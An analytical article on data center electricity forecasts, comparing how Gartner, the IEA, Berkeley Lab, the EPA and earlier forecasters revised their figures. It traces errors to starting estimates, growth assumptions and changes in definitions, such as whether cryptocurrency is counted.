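In November 2025, Gartner forecast that the world's data centers would use 980 TWh of electricity in 2030, only 35 TWh more than the IEA's Base Case. By June 2026, Gartner had raised its 2030 forecast to over 1,200 TWh, and this revision accounts for most of the gap between the two organizations' forecasts.

Forecasts for 2030 can't be checked yet, but forecasts for earlier years give some idea of how large the errors could be. A forecaster may misjudge how much electricity data centers already use, which shifts every later year by about the same percentage. Misjudging growth causes an error that starts small and becomes large after several years. A forecast can also appear wrong only because the forecaster has since changed what it counts.

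### Gartner's forecasts for 2030

| | November 2025 forecast | June 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All data centers, 2025 (TWh) | 448 | 447 |
| All data centers, 2030 (TWh) | 980 | over 1,200 |
| Average growth per year | 16.9% | at least 21.8% |
| AI-optimized servers, 2025 (TWh) | 93 | 95 |
| AI-optimized servers, 2030 (TWh) | 432 | not published |

Gartner's estimate for 2025 barely changed, so the increase of at least 220 TWh comes from faster expected growth. If AI-optimized servers make up 44% to 50% of the new total, Gartner has raised its forecast for them by roughly 100 to 170 TWh. The rest of the increase would be for conventional servers, cooling and other infrastructure.

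Gartner did not explain the revision when it announced the new forecast. One likely reason is that the largest technology companies sharply increased their spending plans for 2026. The IEA, which expected bottlenecks, left its 2030 figure almost unchanged despite those plans.

The November forecast also helps explain where Gartner and the IEA differ. Gartner put data centers at 4% of US electricity consumption in 2025 and 7.8% in 2030. Based on the EIA's total of 4,195 TWh, 4% is about 168 TWh, well below the IEA's 224 TWh and Berkeley Lab's 234 TWh. Tom's Hardware reported a US figure of 204 TWh for 2026, which would be growth of 21% from 168 TWh. The two figures are consistent, so the 204 TWh probably did come from Gartner.

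If total US electricity consumption grows at the EIA's long-run rates, Gartner's 7.8% data center share in 2030 would be about 350 TWh, which is 76 TWh below the IEA's US projection. Gartner's world total in November 2025 was still slightly higher than the IEA's, so its figure for the rest of the world would have to be higher than the IEA's. The world totals were close because these two differences largely canceled out.

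### What the 500 TWh forecast counted

A year earlier, Gartner (2024) had forecast that running "incremental AI-optimized servers" would require 500 TWh a year in 2027. Gartner's current forecast for AI-optimized servers in 2027 is 258 TWh. The two figures probably do not count the same things, so the difference does not necessarily mean that Gartner has cut its forecast by half.

The older forecast seems to include cooling. *Emerging Tech* (Cao, Priestley and colleagues, 2024), the Gartner research that first gave the figure, describes it as the power that infrastructure needs to run the additional AI servers. A chart label reproduced by the Brazilian software association ABES similarly refers to the energy AI data centers need to run AI servers.

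The word "incremental" is harder to interpret. In *Power shortages will soon limit growth of Generative AI*, the Gartner analyst Bob Johnson uses it for the amount that demand grows in a year, but the 500 TWh cannot plausibly mean that. Gartner's figures for 2025, 2026 and 2027, given in ITPro's *Power supply shortages are a ticking time bomb for data center operators*, add up to 1,236 TWh. Johnson put the consumption of all information and communication technology at less than 3% of world electricity in 2024 and expected it to grow by 25% a year, which would add at most about 800 TWh over the same three years.

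Gartner was probably forecasting the yearly consumption of AI servers and their supporting equipment. The table compares that forecast with the current one. Its last row adds a share of cooling and other infrastructure in proportion to server use.

| Electricity use (TWh) | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 forecast | 195 | 335 | 401 | 500 |
| June 2026 forecast, AI-optimized servers only | – | 95 | 175 | 258 |
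| June 2026 forecast, with supporting equipment | – | 147 | 267 | 395 |

With supporting equipment included, the forecast for 2027 fell by about a fifth rather than a half. The figure for 2025 fell by more than half, which suggests that Gartner's main error in 2024 was overestimating current use. If AI had used 335 of the 447 TWh that data centers consumed in 2025, only 112 TWh would have been left for everything else, but Gartner now estimates that conventional servers alone used 193 TWh.

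Either Gartner greatly overestimated AI's consumption in 2024 or it counted many machines that it no longer classifies as AI-optimized. However, it has raised its forecast for growth in consumption between 2025 and 2027, from 49% in the older series to a 2.7-fold increase now.

Gartner's *Solving AI's Power Problem with Nuclear Energy* repeated the older figure in April 2025, seven months before the firm published its much lower estimate for that year. *Estimating data center water use* (2026), a guide for researchers who rely on electricity projections, recommends choosing figures whose underlying data is public and describing the scenario behind them. Without access to Gartner's paid research, readers cannot see the data behind its 500 TWh figure or describe the scenario it assumes.

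### The IEA's forecast for 2026

The IEA's January 2024 forecast is a better test because it covers 2026 and the agency described what it included. As quoted in Open Legal Blog Archive's *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024), the IEA estimated consumption at 460 TWh in 2022 and expected 620 to 1,050 TWh in 2026, with a base case of just over 800 TWh.

All of these figures include cryptocurrencies. The IEA's summary, *Global electricity demand rose moderately in 2023*, mentions this in one sentence, but then attributes the 460 TWh to data centers and says their consumption could exceed 1,000 TWh in 2026. A reader could easily mistake the top of a range that included cryptocurrency mining for a forecast of data center use.

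Data Center Frontier's *IEA Study Sees AI, Cryptocurrency Doubling Data Center Energy Consumption by 2026* reports that cryptocurrencies used about 110 TWh in 2022 and that the IEA expected them to use about 160 TWh in 2026. Excluding cryptocurrencies, the IEA's 2024 base case rises from 350 TWh in 2022 to about 640 TWh in 2026. Interpolating the IEA's current projection gives 554 TWh for 2026, and Gartner now forecasts 565 TWh. If these newer figures are correct, the 2024 base case was about 15% too high.

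The IEA's estimate for 2022 was probably too high as well. In 2025, the IEA estimated that data centers used 415 TWh in 2024 and that their electricity use had grown by 12% a year for five years. At that rate, they would have used about 330 TWh in 2022, 20 TWh less than the IEA's earlier estimate. The table uses these figures to break down the difference between just over 800 TWh and 554 TWh by cause.

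| Reason for the difference in 2026 | Approximate size (TWh) |
|---|---|
| The older forecast included cryptocurrencies | 160 |
| It started from a higher estimate for 2022 | 30 |
| It assumed faster growth from 2022 to 2026 | 55 |
| Total | 245 |

About two-thirds of the apparent error comes from a difference in definition. The forecast growth rate of 16% a year was fairly close to the newer figures' rate of about 14%. Assuming cryptocurrencies use 160 TWh throughout the range, the IEA expected data centers to use between 460 and 890 TWh. The likely outcome is within that range, though the upper end is almost twice the lower end.

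The IEA also underestimated demand in some places. In January 2024, it expected total US electricity demand to grow by 1% a year in 2025 and 2026. A year later, the IEA's *Entering the Age of Electricity* raised the growth forecast to about 2% a year through 2027 and put US demand in 2026 around 100 TWh higher than the earlier forecast. Stronger expected growth in data centers was one of the main reasons.

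The IEA's projection for 2030 has changed much less than Gartner's, from 945 TWh in April 2025 to 950 TWh a year later. The IEA also reports that growth of 17% in 2025 was in line with its projections. This is weak evidence that the projections are accurate, because it covers a single year and the 2025 figure is itself an estimate from the agency's model. If the model uses the wrong figure for how much power each server draws, the projection and the estimate could both be wrong in the same way and still agree.

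### Berkeley Lab's estimates of the past and future

In December 2024, Berkeley Lab estimated that data centers would account for 6.7% to 12.0% of US electricity in 2028. In the 2026 update, Smith and colleagues estimated 9.5% to 15.3% for 2030. Much of the increase comes from extending the forecast by two years. The lab's new central estimate for 2028, 464 TWh, is near the middle of its earlier range.

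The lab lowered its estimates for past years at the same time. Its new figure for 2024, 192 TWh, is at the low end of the range it published in December 2024, and its figures for earlier years are slightly lower too. Smith and colleagues explain that IDC reduced the number of GPUs it reported for 2023 and 2024, and that they now assume AI servers spend less time answering requests.

Forecasts of chip shipments changed much more. IDC cut its figures for 2030 by as much as half. Expected electricity use did not fall with these figures, because each chip draws more power and part of the cut only reflects a change in how IDC counts future chips.

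Other changes raised the estimate. Berkeley Lab now expects 20% more servers of all kinds to be shipped in 2028 than it did in its previous report. It also added custom AI chips, whereas its earlier data covered only GPUs. Based on the sensitivity test described earlier, the 2030 estimate would be about 550 TWh without custom chips, instead of 649 TWh. Some of the increase in the lab's outlook therefore comes from more complete data, not from a change in its view of the market.

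The lab's estimate for 2028 changed little, even though several of its original assumptions turned out to be wrong or at least doubtful, because their effects offset one another. Such effects may not offset one another as closely in the next forecast.

### Predictions from 1999 and 2007

In a 1999 *Forbes* article, "Dig More Coal – The PCs Are Coming," Peter Huber and Mark Mills predicted that the digital economy would use half of the electricity on the grid within a decade. Slides on the National Association of State Energy Officials' 2026 energy outlook website compare this prediction with a later estimate that data centers used about 2% of US electricity in 2010. The rest of the digital economy's equipment could not have made up the difference.

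Huber and Mills were wrong about how much electricity computers were already using, as well as about future use. Mills had estimated that the Internet used 8% of US electricity and that all computers and office equipment used 13%. Jonathan Koomey of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported in 2000 that the rapid growth Mills described "simply does not show up in the data."

One reason was that Mills assumed too high a power draw for a personal computer. Hayes, in *The Computer and the Dynamo*, found that Mills used 1,000 watts for a setup that drew 205 watts. Mills said the difference allowed for network equipment elsewhere, but did not identify that equipment. An error this large in the starting figure would make a forecast almost five times too high even if the growth rate were correct. The figures still spread widely, and Koomey, Calwell and colleagues (2002), in *Sorry, Wrong Number*,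 used them as an example of how analysts and journalists misuse energy statistics.

The EPA made a more careful estimate in 2007. *Energy Efficiency* (2009), a paper on database systems, reported that the agency found data centers used 60 TWh in 2006, or 1.5% of US electricity, and expected their consumption to nearly double by 2010. If they used about 2% of US electricity in 2010, their consumption was about 80 TWh, a third more than in 2006.

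The EPA's starting point was reasonable, so most of its error came from overestimating growth. Consumption did not reach the level the EPA expected for 2010 until many years later. Estimates collected by Smith and colleagues put US data center consumption at only 60 to 80 TWh around 2017 and 150 to 200 TWh by 2023.

### Why electricity use stayed almost flat in the 2010s

The computing done in the world's data centers increased by about 550% between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use grew by only 6%. Hölzle, in *Data centers are more energy efficient than ever*, a post on Google's blog, reports these results from *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020), a study by Eric Masanet and colleagues. An increase of 550% means 6.5 times as much computing, so the electricity used per unit of computing fell by 84%:

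1 − (1.06 ÷ 6.5) = 0.84

That is a reduction of about 20% a year for eight years.

Many forecasters missed this because they extrapolated from demand. AGCI's *March 2020 Research Review* (2020) explains that detailed studies of installed equipment are rare because they take a lot of time and data, so between them other analysts scale up older results. Scaling up 2010 electricity use in line with computing would have overestimated 2018 consumption about sixfold. Northwestern University's *data centers use less energy than you think* (2020) quotes Arman Shehabi, one of Masanet's co-authors, making the same criticism of less detailed analyses. Shehabi also co-authored Berkeley Lab's latest report, which counts equipment partly to avoid this error.

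Operators saved electricity in several ways. New processors did more work per watt. Virtualization software let one server do the work of several that had been mostly idle. Suppose five servers each draw 350 watts when idle and 1,000 watts at full utilization. At 10% utilization, they draw a total of 2,075 watts. One server doing all their work at 50% utilization draws 675 watts, about two-thirds less. Companies also moved their computing from inefficient server rooms to hyperscale data centers. Moving a server from a building with a PUE of 2.0 to one with a PUE of 1.1 saves 45% of the electricity, even if the server does not change.

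Some of these savings are hard to repeat. PUE cannot fall below 1, so eliminating all cooling and other overhead would reduce the world's data center consumption by at most 28% from its 2025 level. Growth at the rate Gartner expects would offset that reduction in less than two years. Enterprise data centers are still inefficient, but they are a smaller part of the total. If they were as efficient as hyperscale facilities in 2030, the IEA's Base Case would be only about 75 TWh, or 8%, lower.

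The larger difference is in demand. AI has become more efficient much faster than conventional computing did in the 2010s, with energy per task falling by at least 90% a year. Electricity use at AI-focused data centers still rose 50% in 2025. If all of that electricity had gone to comparable tasks, the number of tasks would have grown about 15-fold in a year. The real figure is uncertain because these data centers also train models and users are moving to more demanding tasks, but either way demand has grown faster than efficiency.

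Efficiency could still improve more than forecasters expect. Berkeley Lab assumes 20% utilization for servers answering AI requests. If operators doubled that, each server would do twice as much work with only a third more electricity, so half as many servers could meet the same demand. In the IEA's 2025 Headwinds Case, efficiency offsets most of the growth in computing after 2030, as it did in the early 2010s.

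Forecasting flat consumption would also have been a mistake. At 12% annual growth, the IEA's estimate of 415 TWh for 2024 implies about 235 TWh in 2019. A 2019 forecast that extended the slow growth of the 2010s would have been more than 40% too low for 2024.

### What the record implies for 2030

Gartner's forecast for 2030 covers the four years from 2026. The EPA's forecast and the IEA's January 2024 base case also covered four years, counted from the latest estimate of actual use. The EPA expected growth of almost 19% a year, but the outcome was about 7%, an error of around 11 percentage points. Excluding cryptocurrencies, the IEA's error was less than three points. Both forecasts were too high, but two examples are not enough to show that four-year forecasts usually are.

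Recent revisions have also gone both up and down. Berkeley Lab and the IEA have lowered their estimates of past consumption, and between 2024 and 2025 Gartner sharply lowered its figure for AI in 2025. Over roughly the same period, Gartner, Goldman Sachs and BloombergNEF raised their outlooks for 2030. These higher outlooks do not show that the older ones were too low, because both concern years that have not happened yet.

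Beyond the year or two that existing chip orders cover, small differences in annual growth greatly change the forecast total. Consumption has to grow by an average of 20.7% a year to get from 565 TWh in 2026 to 1,200 TWh in 2030. The table shows the 2030 total at other growth rates, assuming Gartner's 2026 figure is correct.

| Average growth, 2026 to 2030 | Electricity use in 2030 (TWh) |
|---|---|
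| 25.7% (five points higher) | about 1,410 |
| 20.7% (Gartner's forecast) | 1,200 |
| 15.7% (five points lower) | about 1,010 |
| 13.7% (the rate that leads to the IEA's Base Case) | 945 |

Gartner changed its forecast growth rate by five percentage points between November 2025 and June 2026. An error of up to that size would put consumption in 2030 between about 1,010 and 1,410 TWh. Gartner's rate would have to be seven points too high for consumption to be as low as the IEA projects. That would be a larger error than the IEA made for 2026 but smaller than the EPA made for 2010.
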